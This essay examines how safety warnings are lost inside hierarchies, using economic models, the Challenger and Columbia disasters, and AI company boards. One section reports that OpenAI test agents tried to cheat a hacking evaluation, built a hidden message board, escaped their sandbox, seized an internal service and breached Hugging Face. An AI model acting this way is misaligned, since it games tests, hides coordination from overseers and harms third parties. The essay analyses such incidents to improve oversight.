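Few managers can judge an evaluator's work directly, so they compare it with their own impression. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) showed that this gives workers a reason to guess the manager's opinion and report that, even if the manager doesn't want flattery. A company that wants people to work hard has to reward good work, and if it can only judge the work by whether it matches what the manager found, it rewards workers for agreeing with the manager.

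This deprives the people higher up of a second opinion. Suppose a board thinks it equally likely that a model is safe or unsafe, and two people who are each right 80% of the time independently report that it is safe. The chance that it is unsafe falls to about 6%. If the second person merely repeated the first, the board would receive the same two reports, but the chance would fall only to 20%.

Prendergast concluded that some companies are better off giving up incentive pay to keep workers honest. Ewerhart and Schmitz disagreed, showing in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* that a well-designed contract can secure both effort and honest reports. A simpler precaution is to have the evaluator write down a conclusion before learning what the team lead thinks.

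### Loss without any intent to mislead

Warnings can disappear even among people who want to pass on everything relevant. The Nautilus Institute's *Axiom 6* (1999) quotes Downs as saying that when many officials each condense a message a little, the final version differs greatly from the original. Each cut may be reasonable, since each reader has less time than the last.

Often nobody has the whole warning. The evaluator knows that the test allowed one attempt, and the team that monitors customers may know that some of them resubmit a refused question 40 times. Either fact alone seems minor, and the two teams may never share what they know. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan used the term "structural secrecy" for the way an organisation's divisions keep information from the people in it.

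Vaughan is better known for another idea, the normalisation of deviance. When a system behaves unexpectedly, people investigate, find a reason to think it is still safe, and carry on. The next time it happens, they compare the behaviour with what they accepted last time rather than with what they originally expected, so a larger deviation looks like a small step. At an AI company, evaluators might find that extra attempts raise a model's score by three points and accept this as a known quirk of the test, then accept five points for the next model and eight for the one after.

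*Groupthink* (Bénabou, 2013) offers an economic explanation of how denial spreads. People who dislike thinking about a bad future may ignore or forget warning signs. If their denial makes things worse for their colleagues, the truth becomes more unpleasant for those colleagues, who then have more reason to ignore it too. In a hierarchy, leaders' mistakes do the most harm to others, so both delusion and realism spread from the top down.

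### Challenger

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets, letting hot gas escape. The night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised against launching.

They did so in a teleconference with managers from NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which oversaw the boosters. Forecasters expected a freezing night, and cold stiffens rubber. On the coldest earlier launch, at 53°F (12°C), an unusual amount of hot gas had leaked past the seals. Thiokol recommended waiting until it was at least that warm. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster project manager, asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. George Hardy, another senior Marshall official, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against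 the contractor's advice.

Thiokol's people then left the call to talk among themselves. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch. A senior executive told the vice president for engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. After about half an hour, four managers reversed the recommendation, and Thiokol told NASA to go ahead.

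NASA approved launches through four levels, from contractors up through project managers such as Mulloy and the shuttle programme's manager in Houston to headquarters. The warning was lost at two successive levels within hours, and according to the presidential commission that investigated the accident, the top officials who made the final decision did not know about Thiokol's first recommendation or its engineers' continuing opposition.

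Prendergast's argument fits the first loss well. Thiokol's managers changed their advice after learning what NASA, their customer, thought, and NASA then treated the new advice as an expert judgement. The second loss resembles Crawford and Sobel's coarse messages, because the next level up received only a "go". A model with a constant rate of loss fits less well, because the warning passed through one level intact, as a written recommendation, and was then lost completely once it met resistance.

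The engineers had also weakened their own case. Their charts concentrated on flights with damaged seals, and one of those flights was in warm weather, so the link with cold looked doubtful. The people on the call also had access to data on the flights without damage, but nobody had put the two sets together. When the commission later did so, it found that seals had been damaged on all four flights with joints at 63°F or colder, but on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or warmer.

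The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Challenger commission, reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* (1986) that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. At the managers' figure, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for about 300 years and expect to lose only one. NASA eventually flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two shuttles, or about 1 in 68.

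Modest trimming at each level can't explain how 1 in 100 became 1 in 100,000. Each of four levels would have to cut the estimate by 82%, and at 30% a time it would take about 20 levels. More likely, the managers never started from the engineers' number. Optimism also didn't rise steadily with rank. For the shuttle's main engines, Feynman found that the manufacturer's engineers put the chance of failure at 1 in 10,000, Marshall's engineers at 1 in 300, and NASA's managers at 1 in 100,000. The manufacturer was below Marshall in the chain, but may have been more optimistic because it had built the engines.

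Past success may have helped to persuade the managers. *Challenger*'s last flight was the shuttle's 25th, and the first 24 had all returned safely. But if the true risk were 1 in 100, there would be a 79% chance of 24 safe flights in a row, so the record was only weak evidence for the managers' estimate over the engineers'. Feynman compared this reasoning to playing Russian roulette and taking comfort from surviving the first shot. Officials had also treated repeated erosion of the O-rings as reassuring, and Motherboard's *The Challenger Disaster's Minority Report* recounts his view that they had "fooled themselves". On one flight, hot gas had eroded a ring to a third of the depth at which it would fail. Officials called this a safety factor of three, although the designers had not meant the rings to erode at all.

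### Columbia

On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank of the shuttle *Columbia* during launch and hit its left wing. Engineers saw the strike on film the next day but couldn't see the damage. Later that year, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board counted three separate requests for images of the wing in orbit. Military satellites or telescopes might have taken them, but managers didn't obtain any. *Columbia* broke up on its return on 1 February, and all seven people aboard died.

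The three requests for images went separately through a photographic team, a contractor's manager and NASA's engineering department, but all of them depended on the managers running the mission. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, asked colleagues whether anyone had a formal requirement for the images, heard of none, and had the inquiries stopped. The engineers assessing the damage had asked through their own department, so she never received their request as a formal requirement. Rodney Rocha, one of their leaders, wrote an email calling the refusal wrong and close to irresponsible. He showed it to a colleague but never sent it, because he did not want to jump the chain of command.

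Within about an hour, the engineers' analysis lost its caveats as it went up and became a reason not to worry. The engineers had used a computer model far outside its tested range. It was calibrated on small pieces of debris, and the foam that hit the wing was about 640 times larger. This comparison appeared at the bottom of a crowded slide whose title suggested that the test data were conservative. A manager who had heard the presentation summarised it for the mission management team, saying that the heat-resistant tiles might be damaged but that he expected no burning through and no threat to the flight. Ham then repeated this for people who hadn't heard, describing the damage as a matter of repairs between flights.

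By then NASA had come to accept foam loss as normal, much as it had accepted damage to the O-rings. The tank was not supposed to shed foam, but investigators found that it had done so on more than 80% of the 79 flights with usable pictures. Each safe return made foam loss look more like a maintenance problem. The investigators judged that a rescue by another shuttle would have been risky but possible if NASA had recognised the damage early in the flight.

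### Did managers suppress the warnings?

The presidential commission on *Challenger* put much of the blame on managers. It concluded that Thiokol's management had dropped its objection to the launch at the urging of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, against the views of its own engineers and "to accommodate a major customer". It was also troubled by Marshall's tendency to keep serious problems to itself. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, testified that the engineers had to show that the launch was unsafe, a reversal of the usual burden of proof. Six months before the accident, he had warned his superiors in writing that a failed joint could cost lives.

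Vaughan went through the records of the booster project and concluded instead that Marshall's managers had followed the rules, and that those rules and shared habits of thought led to the disaster. From 1981 onwards, the engineers who studied the damaged seals had themselves repeatedly judged the risk acceptable and signed documents saying so. On the night of the teleconference, the managers demanded the kind of numerical evidence they always demanded. They told nobody above them about the argument because, under NASA's rules as they understood them, a contractor's approval settled the question at their level.

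Vaughan's explanation is more convincing for the years before the launch than for the night of the call. Engineers and managers had accepted the erosion together, but by that night several engineers no longer did. They said so, and people with more authority overrode them. It is harder to know what those managers believed. Feynman was also unsure whether NASA's leaders had exaggerated the shuttle's safety to protect their funding or had sincerely believed their figures, which would imply "an almost incredible lack of communication" with their own engineers.

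The loss of *Columbia* strengthens Vaughan's argument. Different managers were in charge 17 years later, and no customer was pressing for a launch, since the shuttle was already in orbit. Yet engineers again had to prove there was a danger before they could get the evidence that might have proved it. The investigators criticised individual managers for their lack of interest in the damage, but they drew heavily on Vaughan's work and traced that attitude to the organisation's history.

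Replacing managers who bury warnings would help if suppression were the main cause, but if the cause is a shared belief, their successors will inherit the same reassuring record and the same rules about what counts as settled. AI companies have such rules too. Anthropic, for example, promises its board prompt notice only of substantiated reports. Under a similar rule, NASA's leaders still would not have heard about Thiokol's objection on the night before the *Challenger* launch, because Thiokol had withdrawn it.

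## What happened to early warnings inside AI companies?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers. An agent is an AI model that can take actions by itself, such as running code. The tests measured how well OpenAI's models could hack, so OpenAI had switched off some safeguards and put the agents in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. The agents were trying to cheat on the test, and nobody had told them to attack a real company. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

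OpenAI staff had seen signs of trouble more than six weeks earlier. Most of what outsiders know about those signs comes from the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August, so the company chose which of its failures to describe. The report is still useful because it records what staff noticed and when.

### Six weeks of signs

In May, while OpenAI was training new models, agents began leaving notes for one another in an internal service meant for distributing software. The notes grew into a message board that nobody at OpenAI had intended. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the board and agents accessing the internet without permission. OpenAI does not identify the team or say what it did next.

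On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about unusual activity inside the research network. On-call staff traced it to a hacking test in which agents were using the message board, and advised that the test did not need to stop.

The agents used the service so heavily that it crashed late on 4 July. Responders opened a security incident the next day and found that agents had gained administrator control of the service. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it, which happened to wipe the message board. OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July. According to the company, the existence of the board and the significance of the messages "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response".

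By 8 July, the agents were back on the internet and had built a new board. They broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had been attacked, and OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected.

Another alert went off inside OpenAI on 19 July, and about five and a half hours later responders began stopping the tests. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. Mint's *After rogue AI hack, Hugging Face CEO asks OpenAI for 'radical transparency'* cites a Reuters report that Hugging Face had contained the threat and the FBI knew of the attack by the time OpenAI realised what its agents had done.

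### Where each warning stopped

A warning can fail because someone keeps quiet, someone tones it down, nobody puts together the pieces that different people hold, or someone who has the facts misjudges them. OpenAI's account mostly describes the last two.

| Date | What people at OpenAI saw | What happened next | Likeliest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet | Leaders handling the July incident did not know about the board | Split knowledge |
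| 27 June | On-call staff traced an alert to agents using the board | They let the test continue | Misjudgement |
| 5–7 July | Responders found that agents controlled an internal service | OpenAI fixed the faults it knew of and restarted the tests | Split knowledge |
| 8–18 July | Apparently nothing | The agents attacked Hugging Face | No warning to pass on |

The decision of 27 June is the clearest misjudgement, because the on-call staff had the most important facts. The mistake was harder to see at the time, since an alert about suspicious network activity during a hacking test can look like the test working as planned. OpenAI also describes cheating by models as a common problem that it constantly has to patch, and people who see a problem every week may stop finding it alarming. This would be an example of Vaughan's normalisation of deviance, but OpenAI has published nothing about what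 the responders were thinking.

The warning also stopped much lower down than it would have if four managers had each weakened it in turn. The first people who had to decide whether to act on it decided not to, and their decision appears to have settled the matter, much as a contractor's approval did at NASA.

By 5 July, two groups had seen the message board, and one of them had been responding to a security alert eight days earlier. The leaders of the response still did not know about the board, so OpenAI treated the episode as a break-in and closed the security holes. Someone who knew about the messages would have had reason to ask why agents that were supposed to work alone were cooperating, a question about the models rather than the server. OpenAI now acknowledges that such behaviour does not fit neatly into its categories of safety and security incidents, and that recognising it can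 take several specialist teams.

The sighting in late May was probably the most valuable of the three because training was still under way. OpenAI found that the agents that rebuilt the board in July came from a model it had trained while the first board was available. Stopping the training in May might have kept the model from learning this behavior, which rebuilding a server in July could not remove.

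One team at OpenAI had known about the internet access since late May, though Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, attributed that knowledge to the company. If a director had asked in June whether any agents had escaped their test environment, an executive who had never heard what the team saw might have honestly answered "no."

Nobody seems to have had anything to report between 8 and 18 July, so a better reporting chain would have made little difference. OpenAI had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but was not running it on these tests. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

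### What OpenAI has not disclosed

Silence and softened warnings may have mattered more than the table suggests. A person who keeps quiet usually leaves no record. Softening would show up in the messages staff sent their managers in May and June, which OpenAI has not published. The outside researchers it invited to investigate were asked to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

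OpenAI's technical report describes the company's response to early warnings slightly more mildly than the shorter summary published the same day. The report says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), says they "should have" done so, and adds that weaknesses in how OpenAI escalated early warnings contributed to the incident. A director who read only the technical report would have seen the milder account.

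OpenAI has not published the date when executives or directors first heard about any of this. Once staff had worked out the scope of the attack, they reported regularly to executives, who presumably knew by 21 July, when the company announced its role. Fortune (2026) reported that a spokesperson said on 24 July that the board's Safety and Security Committee was overseeing the review. The committee therefore knew by that date, but may have known earlier. If its members first heard on 20 July, they learned of the problem roughly eight weeks after the first team saw it.

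It is also unclear who approved the restart on 7 July, and whether OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group knew about the message board by then. The company says it is still reviewing how its practices shaped the response, and it has begun writing clearer rules for when staff must escalate. More may come out through the courts or state investigators. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI, and others have asked it to preserve internal documents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI dismissed two researchers who had worked on its investigation, for reasons the two sides dispute (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*), which may make current staff reluctant to provide the missing details.

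### Executives who heard and disagreed

The leaders of the July response lacked a fact that others in the company had, but some executives had received a related warning in writing. Months before the attack, two employees emailed top executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*. Executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said the company added no new security measures.

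Reporters saw messages from the exchange, so the account is better evidence than recollection alone. Still, it mainly gives the employees' side, and the newspaper is suing OpenAI over copyright. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company takes security concerns seriously and has internal channels for raising them, but recognises "a need to move faster".

OpenAI's later findings about its missing monitoring showed that the employees were right about the weak point. Better reporting would not have helped them much, because the same warning would have reached the same executives. They needed either stronger evidence or a different person to decide. By late May, one team had seen agents doing what a lack of monitoring allows, which could have made the employees' general complaint harder to dismiss. No published account mentions anyone connecting that observation to the complaint for the executives.

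"Top executives" may not include Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Employees told The New York Times that Greg Brockman, the company's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the daily security decisions, and that Altman was not closely involved. The newspaper did not identify who answered the emails.

The same article describes a case in which the only problem was that a leader had not heard the warning. Patrick Wardle, an outside security researcher, reported a flaw that could expose a user's private chat logs on a compromised device. The report sat in OpenAI's official reporting programme until Wardle contacted friends at the company and Stuckey directly. They responded, and OpenAI fixed the flaw.

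Staff warnings also led OpenAI to announce on 28 September that it would not release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Its researchers had raised security concerns. The announcement came two months after a very public attack, and it is hard to know whether the same concerns would have stopped a release in the spring.

### The debate over unreleased models

By November, the disagreement had spread from how to test models to whether companies should release or even train them. Mills's 24 November article in Axios drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They described unreleased models that were difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests, and said many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. Some people wanted to keep future models for internal use only, while others wanted to stop training new ones. Several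 employees of leading AI companies said executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and some feared executives would put profits first.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that a model is not safe just because its developer never releases it, and that Anthropic might accept the cost of moving more slowly or holding off. The spokesperson also said Anthropic had recently delayed a model's training to allow more work on security. In the replies Axios quoted, neither company disputed that the debates were happening or addressed the complaint about executives.

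Readers cannot tell how many of the sources work at each company, how senior they are, or whether they have seen the test results. Some sources did not work at the companies. Two dozen people also cannot show how common a view is among all the staff, so "many employees" could mean a small minority or most of a research team. People who talk to reporters may also be trying to win an internal argument. But they have good reasons to stay anonymous, and so many sources are unlikely to have invented the debates. The article is strong evidence that staff disagree about releasing these models, but much weaker evidence about what executives know.

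Other reporting suggests that the general worry had reached company leaders well before November. In September, Altman told employees at a meeting that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, according to two attendees cited in a New York Times article that The Irish Times republished. That same week, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for AI capabilities to improve more slowly. A researcher quoted by Fortune (2026) said that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", and that companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

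After resigning from Anthropic, Jacob Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers express fear in private but choose words for the press that "sound sensible", according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). If so, an official who relies on public statements would underestimate how worried the companies' leaders are.

Executives who share their staff's fears can still seem out of touch. They may think that stopping alone would only let a rival take the lead. If so, more warnings of the same kind probably won't change their minds. Or they may accept that AI is dangerous in general but not know what went wrong in last week's test, just as OpenAI's incident leaders did not know about the message board. The employees quoted by Axios may not be able to tell which explanation is right, because researchers seldom know what the chief executive has read.

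## Why do boards of AI companies hear less than staff know?

Even if everyone lower in the chain passes on the evaluator's doubt, the board committee hears it only if the chief executive does too. Directors are supposed to supervise the chief executive, but most of what they know about the company comes from the chief executive and a few other senior managers. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022), a paper on how AI companies could manage risk, argues that directors who rely this heavily on executives need an independent ally inside the company.

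### What a part-time director sees

*Director Kitchen Cabinets*, which draws on a survey of corporate directors, reports that board members must judge a company's strategy and risks but spend only a limited number of days a year with it. Managers usually draft the agenda, write the papers and present them at the meeting, so directors rarely meet the people who test the AI models. The directors in the survey often turned to advisers they trusted. But an outside adviser can help much less with an unreleased AI model than with a merger, because the adviser has not seen the test results and the director usually has to keep them secret.

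Directors also seldom see an alternative to what management proposes. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach studied the minutes of board meetings in *What Do Boards Really Do?* (NBER, 2012) and found that boards saw only one option on 99% of the issues they discussed. They disagreed with the chief executive 3.3% of the time, and asked for more information or an update on 8% of issues. The boards were not passive, since in 63% of meetings they asked for something, took an initiative or declined to vote with the chief executive. The Israeli government held a controlling stake in all the companies, so the figures may not apply to AI developers. But a board that sees only a plan to launch next week is unlikely to ask what two more weeks of testing would reveal.

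Managers can also comply with a request for information without informing anyone. *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023) warns that a company may delay information, hide the important parts in long documents, or unintentionally misrepresent things. For example, if the single-attempt problem appears on page 140 of an appendix, the chief executive can truthfully say that the committee received it.

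### Why a chief executive might tell a strict board less

Making a board tougher and more independent can lead the chief executive to tell it less, as *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2005; published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2007) showed. Chief executives want a board's advice but not its monitoring. The information they share improves the advice, but it also makes it easier for directors to overrule them.

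In the model, a company must choose one project from many. The chief executive usually knows something relevant that the board doesn't, and he decides whether to share it. The board then gathers some information of its own and chooses how closely to monitor. With probability π, its monitoring succeeds and it picks the project itself. Otherwise the chief executive picks, and the board can only advise him. A more independent board finds monitoring easier, so it monitors more.

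An example with invented numbers shows how the chief executive's choice depends on the board. Suppose keeping control of the decision is worth 10 to him. If he keeps control, the board's advice is worth another 4 when he has informed the board and 1 when he has not. His expected payoff is (1 − π) × (10 + the value of the advice).

| | Chance the board takes over if he says nothing | His payoff | Chance the board takes over if he shares what he knows | His payoff |
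|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly board | 5% | 10.45 | 15% | 11.90 |
| Strict board | 20% | 8.80 | 60% | 5.60 |

The chief executive tells the friendly board everything and the strict board nothing. The strict board still takes control 20% of the time, but it then decides without his information. He would share what he knows with the strict board only if doing so raised its chance of taking control to no more than about 37%. Shareholders may therefore do better with a board that they know will interfere less.

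Adams later looked for signs of this in a survey of directors, *Asking Directors about their Dual Roles*. Directors who saw themselves mainly as monitors felt they took less part in boardroom discussion than directors whose chief executive often asked for advice. This fits the model, but it rests on directors' own impressions. Directors may also come to see themselves as monitors because they feel shut out.

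### When a friendly board learns no more

The result depends on the chief executive wanting advice. If the friendly board's advice were worth only 1 whatever he told it, he would get 9.35 by sharing the information and 10.45 by staying silent, so he would say nothing to either board. Advice on a dangerous test result may often be worth this little to him. Few directors know much about biological weapons, and a chief executive who has decided to launch may expect them only to advise against it.

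Countries such as Germany divide the jobs of advising and monitoring the chief executive between a management board and a supervisory board. Adams and Ferreira find that the chief executive can then speak freely to his advisers, because they won't be the ones to overrule him. Committees can separate the two jobs in a similar way within a single board, as Adams explained in *Is a friendly board a better board?* (2006). But this improves advice more than safety. A safety committee monitors the chief executive, so he still has little reason to volunteer bad news to it.

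A board could instead punish a chief executive who withholds information. Adams and Ferreira set this possibility aside because part-time directors may not know what to ask for, and because punishing silence is unfair if the chief executive sometimes has nothing to report. AI companies' safety rulebooks partly solve this problem by requiring certain reports, so directors can hold the chief executive responsible if one is missing. However, directors are unlikely to notice when doubts go unreported.

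The model also defines the best board as the one that is best for shareholders. A friendly board that hears of a danger and leaves the decision to the chief executive may benefit shareholders but harm everyone else. The model also assumes that the chief executive is the board's main source of information about the company, whereas OpenAI's directors eventually learned a good deal from other people.

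### What OpenAI's directors did not hear

On paper, few technology companies have had a stricter board than OpenAI's in 2022. This nonprofit board could dismiss the chief executive without asking investors. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), Tasha McCauley, who joined the board in 2018, thought the structure could resist investor pressure, but it needed the company's leaders to keep the board informed.

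On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. He returned five days later, after employees protested. The fullest account of what went wrong came out in April and May 2026, when former directors and executives gave sworn evidence in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Musk is a co-founder of OpenAI and now owns a competitor.

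Helen Toner, another director, testified that the board learned about the November 2022 launch of ChatGPT from social media (Daily Journal, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*, 2026). She had seen screenshots on Twitter. Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial, wrote that this hadn't surprised Toner because she was used to the board knowing little. According to Lopatto, Toner had concluded that Altman was not motivated to help the board oversee the company. Shivon Zilis, also a director at the time, said the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release without any communication (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, 2026). Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him, but her account agrees with Toner's on this point.

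OpenAI launched ChatGPT as a "research preview" of technology similar to models it already sold, so executives may simply not have thought it important enough to mention to the board. Even then, directors would hear only about the launches that executives judged important, and ChatGPT, which they weren't told about, made OpenAI famous within weeks.

Rosie Campbell, who had worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified about another release that skipped a check. In 2022, Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, gave some users in India a version of its Bing search engine that ran on GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet announced. The companies' joint safety board was supposed to review such releases first. Madhyamam, summarising an investigation by The New Yorker, reported that OpenAI had advised against the test and that Microsoft went ahead without clearance. McCauley heard about the release informally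 after a board meeting, and Altman had not mentioned it. But according to the same report, OpenAI's leaders did not know about the release at the time, so it is unclear whether Altman withheld the news or had not heard it.

A member of the public could have found signs of the test before some directors learned of it. According to Fortune (2023), a user complained on Microsoft's support forum on 23 November 2022 that the chatbot had told him "you are irrelevant and doomed".

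Mira Murati testified that when she was OpenAI's chief technology officer, Altman once wrongly told her that the legal team had cleared a new model to bypass the internal safety board, according to Futurism's *Under Oath*. Although he said this to an executive rather than to directors, it matters to the board of directors because an executive who believes a review was unnecessary will not report that someone skipped it. In the words Futurism reported, Murati did not say that Altman had lied, and he may have misunderstood the legal team.

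By 2023, McCauley and other directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". Such doubts make even accurate reports much less useful to a board, because directors cannot tell which ones to believe. The directors also had few ways to check what they were told. Toner testified that there was no clear-cut way to test a model for safety, and that the methods of OpenAI's safety board had become only "somewhat less slapdash" over time.

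### How the board found out

The directors acted on their concerns when an insider approached them. Toner said a starting point was when Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a fellow director, confided his worries about Altman. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) reported in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* that Sutskever then wrote the board a memo alleging a "consistent pattern of lying".

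Sutskever had been thinking about Altman's leadership for about a year, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). In his sworn deposition (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*), he said he had waited until most of the board was no longer obviously friendly with Altman. This is a problem for applying Adams and Ferreira's argument to safety, because a friendly board may hear more from the chief executive but less from people with complaints about the chief executive.

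Sutskever's memo was an example of how information changes on its way to a board. Much of its evidence came from Murati, so the directors read one executive's selection of another's material. Murati herself wanted Altman to stay and pressed the board to justify his removal more fully. Sutskever changed his mind and signed a letter calling for Altman's return, saying he wanted to keep the company from being destroyed.

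Several of these witnesses had reasons to think badly of Altman. Toner and McCauley lost their board seats when he returned, and Murati and Sutskever now run AI companies of their own. But they testified under oath and described similar behaviour from different positions, and the board had made the same complaint about candour in 2023, before any lawsuit. The evidence is strong that directors received too little information, but weaker that Altman meant to deceive them.

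### Altman's answer

Altman told the jury, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." He did not accept that the board had fired him for lying and attributed his firing to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). OpenAI dismissed Musk's case as sour grapes from a competitor.

An earlier review partly supports Altman. After his return, OpenAI's new directors hired the law firm WilmerHale to examine the dismissal. In March 2024, OpenAI published a summary of the firm's findings, but not a full report. WilmerHale concluded that the old board dismissed Altman because of a breakdown in trust, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also found that the board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

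The former directors' main complaint was also about trust. A board that distrusts its chief executive's reports cannot oversee safety well, even if every product so far has been safe.

The trial ended without a ruling on the merits. On 18 May 2026, the jury took two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late (Fortune, 2026). According to DW, the verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it and dismissed the claims, and Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

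Altman agreed to return to OpenAI in 2023 only if the old board left and a new one "would work with me". Adams and Ferreira's model suggests he would tell such a board more. Outsiders cannot check this, because OpenAI does not publish the information its directors receive.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI has since tried to make its board's safety oversight less dependent on Altman. In May 2024, it set up a Safety and Security Committee, a group of directors that at first included him. He left that September, when Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. Executives brief the committee on safety tests of major models, and it can delay a release.

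These arrangements gained some legal force in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured. Its business became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside profit, and the nonprofit that controls it became the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, agreed not to oppose the change after OpenAI made written commitments to them. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The committee belongs to the foundation and can order safeguards or halt a release even when the release falls within OpenAI's own risk thresholds.

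Kolter sits on the foundation's board but not on the company's. The undertakings let him attend all meetings of the company's board and see the information it receives about safety. This stops executives from telling the company's directors one thing and the committee another. It does less about information that is filtered out before it reaches the board, because it only lets him see what the board sees. During the Hugging Face attack, for example, Kolter could not have learned this way about a message board that the leaders of OpenAI's response did not know existed.

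The committee also isn't fully separate from the people it watches. When OpenAI restructured, every foundation director except Kolter sat on the company's board, and the undertakings gave the foundation a year to find at least one more director who wasn't on it. Altman was chief executive of both organisations at the time of the trial. Musk's lawyer asked Altman whether he could fire himself, and Altman eventually answered, "I have no present intent of doing so."

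The power to halt a release even when the thresholds would allow it may be the most useful part of the arrangement. In the example, the model scored below the threshold, so a committee that could act only when a threshold was crossed would have to let the launch go ahead. If someone told OpenAI's committee about the evaluator's doubt, it could act on that alone.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

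Anthropic has given the power to appoint a majority of its board to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of trustees who have no financial stake in the company. Directors whom the trustees appoint are freer to displease investors and the chief executive. Anthropic must also notify the trustees before it makes certain major decisions. However, a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

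Appointing independent directors does not inform them, and if Adams and Ferreira are right, executives may tell them less. Anthropic's reporting rules therefore matter more for keeping the board informed than the trust does. Each Risk Report comes with internal criticism that shows directors where informed people disagree, which is more than most boards get. But if a doubt arises a week before a launch, the board may not hear about it until the next report.

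The trustees are a step further from the tests than the directors. To judge whether the board is overseeing safety well, they have to rely largely on what the board and the company tell them.

Google DeepMind has no comparable board. It is part of Google, which Alphabet owns. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, reports to Sundar Pichai, who is chief executive of both Google and Alphabet. The evaluator's doubt would have to pass through at least one more chief executive to reach Alphabet's directors, who also oversee a search engine, a video service, a cloud business and a driverless-car company, and so would have limited time to consider it.

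Alphabet's directors now have more reason to attend to compliance. In 2025, Alphabet settled a shareholder lawsuit over its antitrust problems by agreeing to create a board committee on risk and compliance and to spend $500 million over ten years improving its systems. That committee could hear about dangerous models, but the lawsuit did not concern AI safety.

### The duty to have a reporting system

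OpenAI, Anthropic and Alphabet are all Delaware companies, and Delaware's courts expect directors to make some effort to stay informed. The rule comes from a 1996 case about Caremark, a healthcare company that had paid about $250 million in fines and reimbursements after prosecutors accused it of giving doctors money for referrals. The judge, William Allen, wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure the company has an adequate system for informing them, but that only a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight would make them liable. Later courts held that directors can also be liable if they knowingly ignore warnings from such a system.

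For two decades, shareholders almost never won lawsuits accusing directors of failing to monitor their company. Then in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's Supreme Court let one proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had given people listeria, killing three. Managers had received repeated reports of contamination, but the board's minutes showed no discussion of them. Blue Bell had no board committee for food safety and no rule requiring managers to report on it to the board. The company argued that it followed food regulations and that managers regularly discussed operations with the board. The court replied that a company that makes only food needs a system for the board itself to monitor food safety.

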